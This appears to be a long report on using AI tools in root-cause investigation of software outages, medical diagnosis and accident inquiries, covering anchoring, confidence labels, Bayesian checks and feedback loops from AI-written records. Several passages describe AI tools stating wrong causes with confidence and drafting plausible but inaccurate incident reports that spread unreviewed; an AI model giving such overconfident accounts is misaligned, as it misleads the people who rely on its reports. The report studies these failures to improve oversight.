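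Writing is very different from diagnosis, and nobody has run the same comparison with suspected causes. But the better question is easy to adapt. If a tool suggests that an expired certificate caused an outage, it could require the engineer to name one thing that must be true for the explanation to work, such as that the failing service uses that certificate. One question is enough, since the study gives no reason to think that a longer form would work better.

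### What a confidence label measures

A tool could also help investigators by showing how far to trust each suggestion. In their review *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) list uncertainty indicators among the design choices that affect how much people rely on AI, but add that reliable ones are still hard to compute for language models. The ARGUS researchers had this problem with their prototype, in which the model rated its own confidence and the ratings varied between runs of the same incident.

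They replaced the rating with a fixed rule based on the share of the agent's queries that succeeded and the number of background sources (runbooks, similar past incidents and subsystem notes) that had something relevant. If every query succeeded and at least two sources contributed, the label is "Very High". If one query in ten failed, the label drops to "High", or to "Medium" if no source contributed.

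The label therefore describes how well the agent gathered evidence. Engineers understandably read it as the chance that the diagnosis is right, since that is what "confidence" normally means and what they want to know. Two of the six found the label useful. Three either ignored it under stress or thought it harmful, and one warned that with an early, highly confident label "we guide the team into the wrong direction". Senja and colleagues agree that evidence quality and correctness are different.

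In their own tests, seven of the ten planted faults would get "Very High" under the published rules, and three would get "High". Graders judged two diagnoses only partly correct, and both would be labeled "Very High". All three "High" diagnoses were fully correct. Ten cases are too few to show that the label is misleading in general, but they give no evidence that it predicts correctness.

The rule also favours familiar failures, because runbooks and past incidents raise the label. A new failure that sets off a familiar alert would bring up that alert's usual runbook, and the wrong cause could get a "Very High" label. The label doesn't drop when the cause is in a system that ARGUS isn't connected to, as with the image deleted from Amazon's store.

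Several engineers suggested that gaps in the evidence should lower the confidence label, but nothing should raise it above what the evidence supports. It would be simpler to drop the word "confidence" and show the facts behind the label, such as "11 of 13 queries succeeded, no access to Amazon", which an engineer is unlikely to mistake for a probability.

A true probability has to come from the tool's record. A tool is well calibrated if about 90% of the diagnoses it rates at 90% turn out to be right. But even a well-calibrated rating can mislead on new failures. For example, if a tool rates 100 diagnoses at 90% and correctly identifies the cause of 78 of 80 familiar failures and 12 of 20 new ones, it is right 90% of the time overall but only 60% of the time on new failures. A team that wants to show a percentage should check it separately for familiar and new failures, but most teams will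 have too few new failures to do so.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly and disregard that output. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on the output automatically or too much, particularly when the system gives recommendations for human decisions.

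The article doesn't say whether investigators should commit to a cause before seeing the tool's suggestion, how many causes the tool should show, or whether it should include a confidence label. Awareness of the risk may not be enough to prevent anchoring, since the physicians in Pakistan had spent 20 hours learning about AI and still did worse when its advice was wrong.

Of the tools in this report, the article mainly covers diagnostic software for doctors. AI that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, counts as high-risk if the device needs an outside assessment, as diagnostic software generally does. A general chatbot that a doctor chooses to consult probably falls outside, because the classification depends on the provider's intended purpose.

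Under the EU AI Act, an agent that investigates failures in an ordinary company's software is not high-risk. Safety components in critical infrastructure, such as electricity and water supply, are. But according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), a system that only assists users doesn't automatically count as a safety component if its failure creates no risk to health or safety. A tool that helps grid operators decide what to disconnect during a failure might still qualify. Software that helps investigate a plane crash probably doesn't, since it is not part of the aircraft.

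Amendments in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed these duties. The duties will apply to critical infrastructure and the Act's other listed uses from 2 December 2027, and to AI in products such as medical devices from 2 August 2028. The rules for medical software could change again, because the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would amend the Act's list of product laws. Companies that use any kind of AI must already take measures to support their staff's understanding of it, and this duty does cover on-call teams.

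### An outage, a clinic visit and an accident inquiry

No experiment has compared these choices during a real outage or accident inquiry, so the recommendations here extrapolate from the medical trials.

During a live outage, the tool should give its suggestion first, because time is short and engineers can often test a suggestion quickly or undo a wrong fix. It should start when the alert fires and work from the system's data, without reading the theories in the chat channel. Its first message should name the suspected cause in one sentence, with the query result that best supports it and any system the tool could not reach. The full reasoning and other candidates can go underneath, and the message should not include a confidence label. If two engineers are on call, one should read the message while the other spends the first ten minutes on the data without opening the message. This takes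 almost no extra effort and gives the team a second opinion that the tool hasn't influenced.

In a clinic visit, the doctor should see a list of possible diagnoses before asking any questions, as in Kostopoulou's trial. The list should be in no particular order and appear automatically, because doctors rarely ask for one. Seventeen entries are probably too many for a short appointment. Once the doctor has a working diagnosis, consulting the tool again is worth the time if the illness could be serious or the patient isn't getting better. The doctor should then give the tool the findings without the diagnosis, and ask for other illnesses that would fit.

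An accident inquiry that lasts months has time for investigators to record their own views before they see the tool's. Each investigator should list suspected causes alone, while the tool produces its own list from the same evidence. The chair can then combine the lists in random order, without marking who or what suggested each cause. People rarely change their minds after committing to a list, so the group should have to discuss every cause, including those that appeared on only one list. Whenever important new evidence arrives, such as a laboratory result, the investigators should run the tool again, giving it only the evidence and not their preferred theory.

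## Checking the suggested cause against its rivals

Someone has to check whether a tool's suggested cause is right. People naturally look for evidence that fits the suggestion, and that evidence may fit another cause just as well.

### A lost cache that looked like a capacity problem

In *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, a March 2026 software conference talk, Alex Palcuie described a failure that Claude kept explaining wrongly. Palcuie, who works on the Anthropic team that keeps Claude running, uses Claude to investigate its own outages.

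When someone sends Claude a prompt, the servers first process the whole text, then produce the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. They save the results of the first stage in a "KV cache" so that they don't have to reprocess the text for every token. The cache can take up gigabytes and is easy to lose. When the servers lose it, they have to reprocess many prompts, and nobody has set aside computing power for that.

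Palcuie's graph of such an outage shows requests roughly doubling just as errors appear, and both later falling together. Whenever Palcuie asked Claude about a graph like this, Claude attributed the outage to a rise in requests and recommended more servers. Palcuie corrected it six or seven times. A note in Claude's standing instructions dealt with this case, but Palcuie expected the model to keep confusing correlation with causation in other situations. Palcuie also warned that a new colleague would immediately believe the capacity explanation.

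The team had seen this failure many times. Claude may have favoured capacity because, at least in the public text a model learns from, a rise in both requests and errors usually means too many users. So a tool can anchor on a cause that is common in general and miss one that is common in the system it is investigating.

Palcuie recalled a few outages and did not count how often Claude was wrong. Anthropic has released newer models since the talk, and they may read this graph correctly. In an interview for QCon London (2026), the conference where the talk took place, Palcuie said that the model sometimes finds a problem faster than a person can and sometimes "feels like an overconfident junior".

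### Four causes and two pieces of evidence

Bayes' rule shows why the graph could not settle the question. Suppose, using invented numbers, that too many users for the servers (a capacity problem) caused 60% of past outages of this kind, a bad software release caused 25% and a lost cache caused 10%. The remaining 5% is for causes nobody has listed.

The investigator sees that server load is up but the number of user requests is flat. For each cause, the table gives the probability of each observation if that were the true cause.

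| Cause | Starting share | Chance of higher load | Share after seeing higher load | Chance of flat user traffic | Share after seeing both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity | 60% | 0.9 | 78% | 0.05 | 17% |
| Bad release | 25% | 0.2 | 7% | 0.8 | 26% |
| Lost cache | 10% | 0.9 | 13% | 0.9 | 52% |
| Unlisted cause | 5% | 0.3 | 2% | 0.5 | 5% |

Each value in the fourth column is the starting share times the chance of higher load, divided by the total of these products. The products are 0.54, 0.05, 0.09 and 0.015, which add up to 0.695, so capacity gets 0.54 / 0.695, or 78%. The last column repeats the calculation with the second piece of evidence.

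An investigator who watched only the leading cause, capacity, would see its probability rise from 60% to 78% and might feel that the evidence had confirmed it. But a lost cache also became more likely. Both causes predict a higher load equally well, so capacity remained six times as likely as a lost cache after the investigator checked the load. The load was evidence only against the other two possibilities, and more graphs of it would not help to choose between capacity and the cache.

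Flat user traffic is 18 times as likely with a lost cache as with a capacity problem. Seeing it changes the odds from 6 to 1 in favor of a capacity problem to 3 to 1 in favor of a lost cache.

The ranking can change with different starting shares. If lost caches caused only 2% of past outages and capacity 68%, the same evidence would make the bad release the most likely cause at 42%, followed by capacity at 32% and the lost cache at 17%. Capacity would still have fallen from 68% to 32%, so an investigator would have good reason to stop adding servers and look at the other causes. Rough estimates are often enough to decide what to check next.

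The calculation also assumes that only one of the causes is true. In practice, a bad release might wipe the cache, and the team would have to decide which cause to list that under. The calculation further assumes that the pieces of evidence are independent of each other once the cause is known. A tool may list processor use and queue length as separate findings, though both may measure load. Counting load twice would wrongly cut the probability of a bad release from 7% to under 2%.

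### Five checks before accepting a cause

An investigator can do most of this without any arithmetic. The first check is to add a line for an unlisted cause, even if the tool's list looks complete. Suppose that, after the two pieces of evidence above, the team learns that the errors affect customers in only one country. Each of the three listed causes would produce that pattern 1% of the time, and some unlisted cause would produce it 20% of the time. The probability of an unlisted cause then rises from 5% to 50%. If the team had left out that line, the lost cache would have stayed at 55%, because the pattern is equally unlikely under all three listed causes.

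The 20% chance is little more than a guess, since nobody can say what an unknown cause would predict. It is easier to keep a list of observations that no suspected cause explains. *Grounded Continuation* (2026), which describes software that tracks the reasoning in a conversation, works through an outage in which traffic had tripled. The software marks the increase as a fact that none of the engineers' theories predicts, and it keeps the question open as they drop one theory and discuss others. Eventually an engineer suggests that a bug is making the website's own code send requests in a loop. As in Palcuie's case, the extra traffic was an effect of the fault.

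In another of Palcuie's stories, Claude itself kept investigating after finding a plausible cause. On New Year's Eve, Claude was returning server errors, and within seconds the investigating model traced them to a fault in the image-processing code. That code had been running for weeks, so the fault did not explain why the errors began that night. Claude then found that each failing request contained exactly 22 images. About 200 accounts were sending them, out of roughly 4,000 created in the same period, and the others were dormant. Claude concluded that this was fraud. Palcuie would have recorded a software bug and would not have called in the abuse team.

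The second check is to write down what else should be true if each cause is right. One common prediction is that something changed shortly before the failure. When an engineer at Anthropic asked Claude why about 44 tests had stopped running, it found that they had disappeared when somebody switched on a feature that morning. That was a good lead, but a recent change is weaker evidence the more often things change. Suppose a release goes out in the half hour before 20% of incidents by chance. A recent release is then five times as likely if a release caused the incident as if something else did.

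*AI in SRE*, a Google paper by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues, reports that organisations are aiming for up to four times the productivity as AI writes more of their code. If that meant four times as many releases, the chance of a recent release being a coincidence would rise from 20% to about 59%, and a recent release would be only 1.7 times as likely when it was the cause as when it wasn't. Palcuie gives Claude a curated record of changes across the company, but has to restrain it when it announces a root cause, because it has usually found several possible ones.

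The third check is a test that separates the two leading causes. The tool often proposes a different test. For example, after suggesting a capacity problem, it may offer more graphs of load. The team that runs Kiro, Amazon's AI coding service, had an alarm that looked like a shortage of capacity for an entire model, which should cause errors everywhere. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes how an agent matched each error to the servers that had handled the request and traced 96.5% of the errors to two isolated groups of servers. That ruled out a general shortage and led to the discovery of a hidden bug in another system that Kiro depends on.

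Next, the investigator should list the data that the tool could not access. In the cache example, a tool that can read server load but not the number of user requests can never get past 78% for capacity, however well it reasons. The gap matters less if another source covers it. When the Kubernetes agent ARGUS was investigating a failed machine, the cluster refused four of its queries about the machine, but ARGUS worked out from recent events and other measurements that the machine had stopped reporting. For each suspected cause, the investigator can note which record would show it and whether the tool can access that record.

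The last check is to decide, before running the test, what result would make you drop the leading cause. For instance, a team could agree to stop treating an outage as a capacity problem if user traffic is within 10% of its level at the same time last week. Saying in advance what a result would mean makes it harder to explain away. The Therac-25's manufacturer never made such a commitment, and it kept its theory of a faulty switch even though nobody could make the switch fail.

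The five checks together might take ten minutes, which is too long for a minor ticket. If there is time for only one, it should be the test that distinguishes between the two leading causes.

### The method of competing hypotheses

Intelligence analysts have a formal version of these checks, called the analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH). Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, designed it to stop analysts from looking only for support for what they already believe. The analyst draws a table with a column for each hypothesis and a row for each piece of evidence, then marks whether each piece is consistent with each hypothesis. Evidence that fits every hypothesis equally well doesn't help the analyst choose between them, so it can be removed. The analyst then counts only the evidence against each hypothesis, and the one with the least is the most likely.

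In the cache example, this gives the right answer. Flat user traffic counts against a capacity problem, the higher load counts against a bad release, and nothing counts against the lost cache. But the rule also favors vague causes. "Some kind of network trouble" predicts so little that almost no evidence will be inconsistent with it. An "unlisted cause" line would have the same advantage and could be chosen every time. The method also ignores how common each cause is.

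American and British government handbooks recommend ACH, but there is little evidence that it works. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) ran the most informative trial, reported in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*. They randomly assigned 50 British intelligence analysts to half a day of ACH training or no training, then gave them all the same problem. The analysts had to say which of four fictional tribes a captured man most likely belonged to. They knew each tribe's share of the population and how common 12 characteristics, such as speaking a certain language, were in each. By Bayes' rule, the most likely tribe was the Conda, with a probability of 46%.

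Of the analysts who used ACH, 36% chose the Conda, compared with 33% of those who did not. With only about 25 people in each group, the trial could easily have missed a real benefit or harm of 20 percentage points. Both groups did poorly, since random guessing would have been right 25% of the time.

The method did change how the analysts worked. Those trained in it were more likely to consider which evidence distinguished between the tribes (80% against 32%) and to check whether their conclusion would survive a change in their assumptions (60% against 4%). But only 12% of them used the tribes' shares of the population, compared with 52% of the others. This mattered, because the evidence alone supported the tiny Acanda tribe about as strongly as the Conda, and the Conda came out ahead only because they were six times as numerous. (Dividing the final probabilities by the population shares gives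 about 1.6 for the Acanda, 8% over 5%, and 1.5 for the Conda, 46% over 30%.)

The trained analysts also often departed from the method. Only five of the 25 relied on the contrary evidence alone, and only one applied the scoring rule consistently. In 36% of cases, their final conclusion did not match their own table. Dhami and colleagues suggest using software to reduce the mental effort and recommend alternatives to ACH, including Bayes' rule and asking people to consider the opposite of what they believe.

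Earlier trials were even smaller. In one with 24 participants, which Dhami and colleagues review, ACH reduced bias only among people without experience in analysis, and it did not make either group readier to change their minds. In a larger trial, *Test of the analysis of competing hypotheses in legal decision-making*, Maegherman, Ask and colleagues asked 191 law students to choose questions about a criminal suspect. Students taught about ACH and those given only general information about bias both preferred questions that could clear the suspect, so there was little bias for ACH to reduce. Only about a third of the students taught about ACH said they had used its table.

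None of these trials involved an outage or an illness, but they are a reason to expect little from giving investigators a form to fill in. They don't show whether a specific test helps. Investigators could still ask which evidence distinguishes between the causes, as in ACH, but drop its scoring rule. The table should also include how common each cause is.

### Software that checks its own suggestions

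Some agents include checks of this kind. The simplest is an evidence gate, a rule that stops an agent from reporting a cause until it has collected certain data. For most problems with a running program, the gate that Senja and colleagues gave ARGUS requires the program's state and at least one confirming signal from the logs, measurements or recent events. If either is missing, the gate rejects the report and lists the missing evidence, and the agent continues investigating. If the agent runs out of queries before it passes the gate, the report gives the reason for stopping, but in a section that is collapsed by default.

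The gate prevents an agent from guessing without looking at evidence, but it does not check whether the evidence also fits another cause. In the cache example, an agent could pass the gate with the state of the servers and a graph of rising load, and then report a capacity problem. In one of ARGUS's own tests, a program kept crashing and all six of the agent's queries succeeded, but the diagnosis left out a reference to the program's configuration, and graders judged it only partly correct.

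*OntoAct* (2026) describes a stricter design, in which each hypothesis comes with readings that should hold if it is true. The software refutes the hypothesis if one reading fails and confirms it if all of them hold. The agent cannot leave out a reading that a known failure pattern requires, which stops it from choosing only convenient predictions. But if two hypotheses predict the same readings, the software can confirm both, so the design still needs a reading that would differ between them.

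A second agent can also review the work. LaunchDarkly, a software company, has a "validator" agent that compares the evidence and the proposed repair with the original alert. It can approve the plan, rewrite it or pass the case to a person. LaunchDarkly doesn't report how often the validator catches a wrong cause. Dr. Challenger had a similar role in Microsoft's medical panel.

Agents can also pursue several causes at once. The Kiro team's lead agent uses the strongest available model and hands routine work to many cheaper ones. It sends difficult judgements to models from three different companies and collects more evidence when they disagree. Somarouthu describes an alarm at 2:33 on a Sunday morning, for which the agent posted a diagnosis in 13 minutes and 35 seconds. It had narrowed the cause down to a software bug or a problem with scaling capacity, and left the engineer to decide what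 to do next. This presents an unresolved case well, but the account comes from the team that built the system and doesn't compare it with a simpler agent.

Vendors offer similar evidence. Grafana Labs' *A tale of two incident responses* reports that, in a single incident, the company's assistant, which tests several hypotheses in parallel, found a cause 3.5 times faster.

*From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* compares a system for Volvo's driverless trucks with a single agent that uses the same model and tools. The system's parallel analysts must give predictions for each hypothesis and at least one piece of evidence against it, or say that they found none. In tests on 12 past incidents whose repair was known, the correct code file was among the system's top three suggestions in 10 cases, compared with 8 for the single agent. The researchers acknowledge that this difference could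 be chance. The system cost a median of $8.69 per incident, and the single agent $0.94. One engineer accepted one of the system's three explanations in nine cases, while a second engineer did so in only four.

One incident shows both the strength and a weakness of this design. A truck moving under a reduced speed limit stopped at the edge of a ramp, and in some repeat runs drove onto it. The person who reported the problem had seen the truck briefly exceed the limit and blamed the speed control. All three of the single agent's suggestions followed this theory. The real fault was that the truck searched for dangerous terrain only below a certain speed, so the search switched off when the truck briefly sped up. The excess speed fit both explanations. An analyst that had never seen the reporter's theory found the true cause, but the system ranked it third because it ranks hypotheses higher when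 several analysts reach them.

That ranking rule is risky for new failures because only one analyst is likely to find an unusual cause. The analysts also all use the same model, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent people. A team using such a tool should look at causes that only one analyst proposed, especially if they explain something the other causes don't.

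*Supporting Industrial Test-Failure Analysis with LLM-Based Systems* (2026) compared one agent with several on failures in the nightly software tests at a second company, Westermo, which makes industrial network equipment. The version with several agents was about three times slower and cost twice as much, but its reports were no better. Engineers valued the reports mostly for pointing them to relevant log entries, even when they rejected the suggested cause.

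There is no good evidence yet that several agents check a cause better than one, and the best choice probably depends on how misleading the starting information is. Riddell and colleagues counted an agent as anchored if it offered fewer than two reasonable alternatives, but an agent can list five causes without testing any of them. Before buying a more elaborate system, a team could ask a single agent what result would distinguish between its first two suggestions. The second suggestion is also worth checking, because the single agent in the Volvo test named the right location in the code in its second suggestion in eight cases and in its first in six.

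### Repairing the system without losing the evidence

During an outage, the quickest repair may destroy evidence of the cause. Restarting a server clears its memory and closes its connections. By counting the connections while a mail server was failing, Microsoft's engineers could see that a single process had used up its ports. After a restart, the count would have looked normal.

Palcuie, like Google, advises engineers to stop the harm first and study prevention later. If Claude suggests rolling back a release and that is easy to do, the team should do it and see whether the errors fall. This makes sense when a mistaken repair does little harm, because waiting to be certain of the cause would keep users offline longer.

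But a successful repair is weaker evidence than it seems. In the cache example, errors would fall after the team added servers if the problem really was capacity, but they might well fall even if it wasn't, because the extra servers would help to work through the repeated processing. Like the graph of rising load, the repair fits both causes, and the team might record the wrong one with more confidence than before. Reversing a release has a similar problem, because it usually restarts the software as well, and the restart alone may have cured the fault.

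A failed repair can be evidence against the suspected cause. In *OntoAct*, if the agent repairs a suspected cause and the problem continues, the software counts that cause as refuted. This is a useful default, but it can rule out a real cause if there are two faults or the repair didn't work. Before a repair, an engineer can spend a few seconds writing down what should happen if the suspected cause is right, and how soon.

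A restart can even cause an incident. In another of the Volvo cases, a test tilted a truck's trailer while its body was raised to unload, and a safety check stopped the truck. Somebody restarted the task remotely, which created a new safety check that reported a safe angle until its timer ran out. The truck finished unloading before then, at the same dangerous angle. Three analysts that had not seen the reporter's theory identified this mechanism because the neutral record of the incident still mentioned the restart. A team should therefore record the time of every repair attempt, including those that seemed to do nothing.

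Some evidence takes little time to save. When the alert fires, a script can copy the recent logs and record the running processes and open connections. If many servers are failing, the team can take one out of service without restarting it and repair the rest. Agents with read-only access suit this work because they can collect data while an engineer works on the repair, and they cannot change the system. On the Kiro team, 96.9% of the agent's actions only read data.

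Suppose saving evidence makes every outage two minutes longer, but in one outage out of ten it lets the team find a fault that would otherwise cause another hour-long outage. The team loses two minutes per outage and saves six on average. If each extra minute does serious harm, for instance because the system is corrupting customers' data, the repair should come first.

Doctors face the same conflict when they suspect a serious blood infection. An antibiotic can kill the bacteria that a laboratory needs to identify the infection, so doctors normally take a blood sample first. If taking the sample proves difficult, they don't delay the antibiotic for long.

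Investigators can preserve the wreck of a crashed aircraft for months because nobody has to repair it, but there is pressure from the airline, which wants to fly its other aircraft of the same type again. When BOAC put its modified Comets back into service, it was in effect testing a repair with passengers on board. A test in a water tank could have shown on the ground whether the repair worked.

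## Writing the cause into the record

An investigation ends when somebody enters a cause in the incident's record. Tools that draw on past incidents will later read that entry, so a mistake in it can mislead people who never worked on the incident.

### One round of the loop

An entry that names the wrong cause affects later suggestions. The tool may retrieve it when a similar incident occurs and offer that cause as a precedent. The entry also makes that cause look more common than it is, and the true cause less common.

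Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company has 1,000 incidents, 600 of which share a common cause. The tool wrongly names that cause in 30% of the other 400, or 120 incidents. Reviewers catch half of these errors and accept the other 60. The record then lists the common cause for 660 incidents, or 66% instead of the true 60%.

The six points amount to 60 wrong entries, which are 15% of all the incidents with less common causes. A cause that occurred only once has a 15% chance of leaving no entry. If it leaves none, it will count as a new failure the next time it occurs.

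In practice, the losses would be uneven, because the tool is most likely to confuse the common cause with others that produce the same symptoms. It may also attribute a common failure to a rare cause. If reviewers accepted 60 errors of that kind too, the common cause's share would be correct at 60%, but 120 entries would be wrong.

### When the error grows

If the tool made the same share of mistakes every year, the common cause's recorded share would stay at 66%. The error grows only if wrong entries lead the tool to make more mistakes. Suppose each percentage point by which the record overstates the common cause adds two points to the tool's 30% error rate. The table shows the common cause's recorded share in each round, depending on how many of the tool's errors reviewers accept.

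| Errors accepted | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter | 63.0% | 63.6% | 63.7% | 63.7% |
| Half | 66.0% | 68.4% | 69.4% | 69.9% |
| All | 72.0% | 81.6% | 89.3% | 100% |

With reviewers who catch half of the errors, the share levels off at 70%. With reviewers who catch none, every less common cause has disappeared from the new entries by the fifth round. (The table assumes that the tool uses only the latest round's records. If it also used older ones, the shares would rise more slowly.)

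Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, proved a limit on how much bias can grow when developers retrain a model on a mixture of people's labels and its own. Suppose each round adds m examples that people labelled and k that the model labelled, and that the model never exaggerates a bias in its training data by more than δ. The total distortion then never exceeds δ × (m + k) / m. If δ is two percentage points, the limit is four points when people label half of the new examples and 20 points when they label one in ten.

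The proof requires people's labels to be independent of the model. An engineer who accepts a suggestion without checking it therefore adds to k, even though a person closed the ticket. The formula is only a rough guide for tools that look up past incidents, because they work differently from retrained models.

Taori and Hashimoto also describe photographs of health workers in which nurses outnumber doctors two to one and nothing distinguishes them. A model that always picks the likelier label is right 67% of the time, but it labels everyone a nurse, so the new data contains no doctors. A model that labels a random two thirds as nurses preserves the proportions but is right only 56% of the time. Investigators face the same tradeoff when two causes produce identical evidence. The likelier cause is the best one to test first, but if they enter it every time, the other cause disappears from the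 record.

### What stored mistakes do to later answers

Adam, Chang and colleagues simulated the loop with hospital data in *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* (2022). Their model predicted which intensive-care patients would die within 48 hours. If it wrongly predicts death, doctors may switch the patient to palliative care, and the patient may then die, which makes the prediction look correct. As they updated the model each year with records corrupted this way, it got worse at predicting the true outcomes, while its performance against the corrupted records could seem stable. Most of the experiments assumed the worst case, in which every wrong prediction changed the record.

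Agents that look up their own past work can get worse without retraining. In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested an agent that answered questions about hospital records. With a fixed memory of 100 examples, it was right 16.9% of the time. Accuracy fell to 13.0% when it also stored every answer it gave, and rose to 38.9% when it stored only answers that matched the known correct ones. A driving agent showed the same pattern, but storing everything barely hurt an agent that classified network attacks.

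Using a language model to decide which answers to store raised the hospital agent's accuracy to 31.4%, but the driving agent did worse this way than with its fixed memory. All of these agents used GPT-4o-mini, a small and now outdated model. Newer models might copy fewer mistakes, but they would still need some way to recognise a wrong record.

An unconfirmed diagnosis in a medical record is a closer parallel to a suspected cause. In *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*, Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci (2026) had a language model insert an unconfirmed diagnosis, worded as a possibility, into the records of 300 hospital patients. A second model then summarised each patient's stay. The inserted diagnosis appeared in 24.6% of summaries when it was one that often accompanies the patient's main illness and in 16.1% when it was one that rarely does, though that difference could be chance. Standard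 measures of the summaries' quality did not detect the problem.

The second model almost always kept the diagnosis as a possibility and stated it as fact in at most 0.6% of cases. This is encouraging because it suggests that a diagnosis can be copied without losing its uncertainty. But a doctor who reviewed 14 clear examples found that seven had reached the summary, and judged five of those likely to cause unnecessary tests or change the patient's care.

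Nobody has yet followed real records through many rounds. He, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability*, simulated the extreme case by training each generation of a model only on the previous generation's output. By the fourth generation, masses, nodules and fractures had disappeared from their sample of generated radiology reports, while common findings such as pneumonia remained. Mixing in real data and filtering for quality preserved much more variety. Hospitals and companies will normally have some human-written records, so this experiment shows the direction of the effect more than its likely size.

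### Incident reports written by AI

The record is often a whole report rather than one line, and writing it is tedious because somebody has to build a timeline from hundreds of messages. Palcuie gives Claude the incident's chat channel, the transcript of the video call and a template, and gets back a readable draft.

Palcuie nevertheless calls Claude "really bad at root causes". It settles on one thing, such as a software release, when the explanation usually involves several conditions. It also has no access to information nobody wrote down, such as why a team never tested its backup database. A readable report that is about 80% right is easy to believe, and Palcuie has seen such documents spread through a company without review and cause a "loss of truth".

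The team therefore tells Claude to add a to-do for a person wherever it is unsure, and a report isn't official until someone has resolved every to-do. Palcuie finds this helpful but imperfect. Claude can mark only the doubts it has, so a confident mistake gets no to-do. After the corrections, Claude is much better at summarising the collection for planning, which is a good reason to make them. This is one engineer's experience, reported without error rates.

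Six test engineers at Westermo had similar concerns after judging AI-written reports on two test failures. They warned that a plausible but wrong conclusion could continue to influence an investigation after they had put the report aside. One said that if a report calls something normal, "you might not even think about looking there". *Supporting Industrial Test-Failure Analysis with LLM-Based Systems* also reports that wrong timestamps sometimes made the cited log entries hard to find. The engineers suggested hiding the sections on assumptions and limitations at first. That makes sense during an investigation, but the permanent record should keep both sections, because a later reader can't ask the agent what it assumed.

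### An agent that proposed changes to runbooks

Runbooks are another part of the record. *Human-in-the-Loop Runbook Improvement with Agentic Support Automation* (D'Antonio and Xie, 2025) describes a 17-week field study at Amazon Web Services, covering 232 tickets and a team of eight engineers who took turns on call for a data reporting service.

During the first eight weeks, an agent read the runbooks and posted an initial assessment on each new ticket, typically within 36 seconds. In the remaining nine weeks, a second agent also reviewed each ticket after the engineers closed it. It compared the first assessment with what had solved the problem, treated any difference as a gap in the runbooks, and proposed an edit. The engineers decided which edits to make.

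The runbooks grew by a third over the study, from about 61,000 words to 82,000, but the engineers made fewer changes per ticket once the agent was proposing them. The weekly figures list 28 runbook changes for 77 tickets in the first phase (0.36 per ticket) and 21 for 155 tickets in the second (0.14 per ticket). The text gives 28 as the total for the whole study, which appears to be the first phase alone. Tickets per week had nearly doubled, and D'Antonio and Xie observe that busy engineers write less documentation. The agent may have helped, but not enough to make up for the extra work.

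D'Antonio and Xie also report that the time to resolve tickets fell. Their weekly figures support this mainly for the later part of the first phase. The average time to resolve automatic alerts rose from 4.2 days in the first phase to 4.7 in the second. The study had no control group and no measurements from before the agent arrived, so it can't show whether the agent made the team faster or slower. The engineers liked the agent and wanted to keep it.

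In a few incidents the cause was entirely new, and the agent offered little beyond generic advice. When a faulty internal library caused a failure, the agent retrieved a loosely related runbook on dependency problems. The engineer found the cause without it and wrote a new runbook, which the agent could not have done. Reviewers also caught a proposed step to check a log file that did not exist.

Engineers who got the same suggestions from the agent tended to converge on similar solutions. D'Antonio and Xie count this as a benefit, and it probably is one for routine failures. But it also means that five tickets with the same recorded cause may be little stronger evidence than one. D'Antonio and Xie advise teams not to let an agent read its own feedback, because it can come to treat a bad solution as correct.

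### What to record and why

A team should record the tool's suggestion in a separate field from the cause that people confirmed. It can then calculate how often it accepts suggestions and how often the accepted ones turn out to be wrong. When retraining the tool, the team can also leave out cases that the tool influenced. *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment* (Colacci, 2025) suggests that removing such cases may reduce contamination in a hospital model. The University of Michigan's *What's the impact of predictive AI in the health care setting?* calls for hospitals to track which patients a model's predictions have affected.

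The investigator should add a line on why they accepted or rejected the AI's suggestion. Sánchez supports a similar recommendation that doctors should be able to justify following AI advice with reasons other than that the system gave it.

The record should also grade how the team confirmed the cause. Four grades are probably enough:

- someone reproduced the failure by recreating the cause
- a repair had a specific effect that someone had predicted beforehand
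- the evidence fits this cause and counts against its main rivals
- the evidence fits this cause, but nobody tested a rival

If a team added servers after a lost cache and the errors stopped, "capacity" would get only the lowest confidence grade as the cause. A tool could then show it as a possible cause rather than an established one.

But counting only the well-confirmed entries would distort the base rates, because familiar causes are usually easier to confirm. Suppose the company in the first example confirms 80% of its 600 common failures and half of the other 400. The common cause would then account for 480 of the 680 confirmed entries, or 71%. The true share is 60%, and the tool's errors raised the recorded share only to 66%.

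The form should accept "unknown" as a cause, because a tired engineer who has to enter something will probably enter the usual cause. To discourage teams from choosing "unknown" too readily, the form can ask which causes they ruled out and how. Analysts need to include these entries in the total when they calculate base rates. If 100 of the 400 less common incidents end as "unknown" and an analyst leaves them out, the common cause's share rises from 60% to 67%, even though every entry is correct.

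Every few months, someone should also re-open a random sample of closed cases, without seeing the recorded cause or the tool's suggestion. In the first example, 60 of the 660 entries for the common cause were wrong. A random sample of 50 of those 660 would include four or five wrong entries on average, and the chance of including none is under 1%. The team can use the number of wrong entries in its sample to estimate how many there are in the whole record.

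Adam and colleagues provide some evidence for re-opening cases at random. They compared two models. The first made wrong predictions for 20% of surviving patients, but a random half of those errors never reached the record. The second used a stricter threshold and made wrong predictions for only 10%, all of which were recorded. Both began with about the same number of wrong records, but the first model deteriorated much less. The stricter threshold had removed only borderline errors, while random correction also removed some that the model was confident about. A team that re-opens only low-confidence cases would miss those confident errors.

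Re-opening a case can also reveal a wider problem. In the bank study where AI reattributed many incidents from outside factors to the bank's own code, Jin and colleagues searched 5,535 projects for one defect and found it in 415 files. But they acknowledge that there is no definitive list of root causes to check such findings against. Re-opening also works only if the team saved the evidence at the time, because the logs may have expired.

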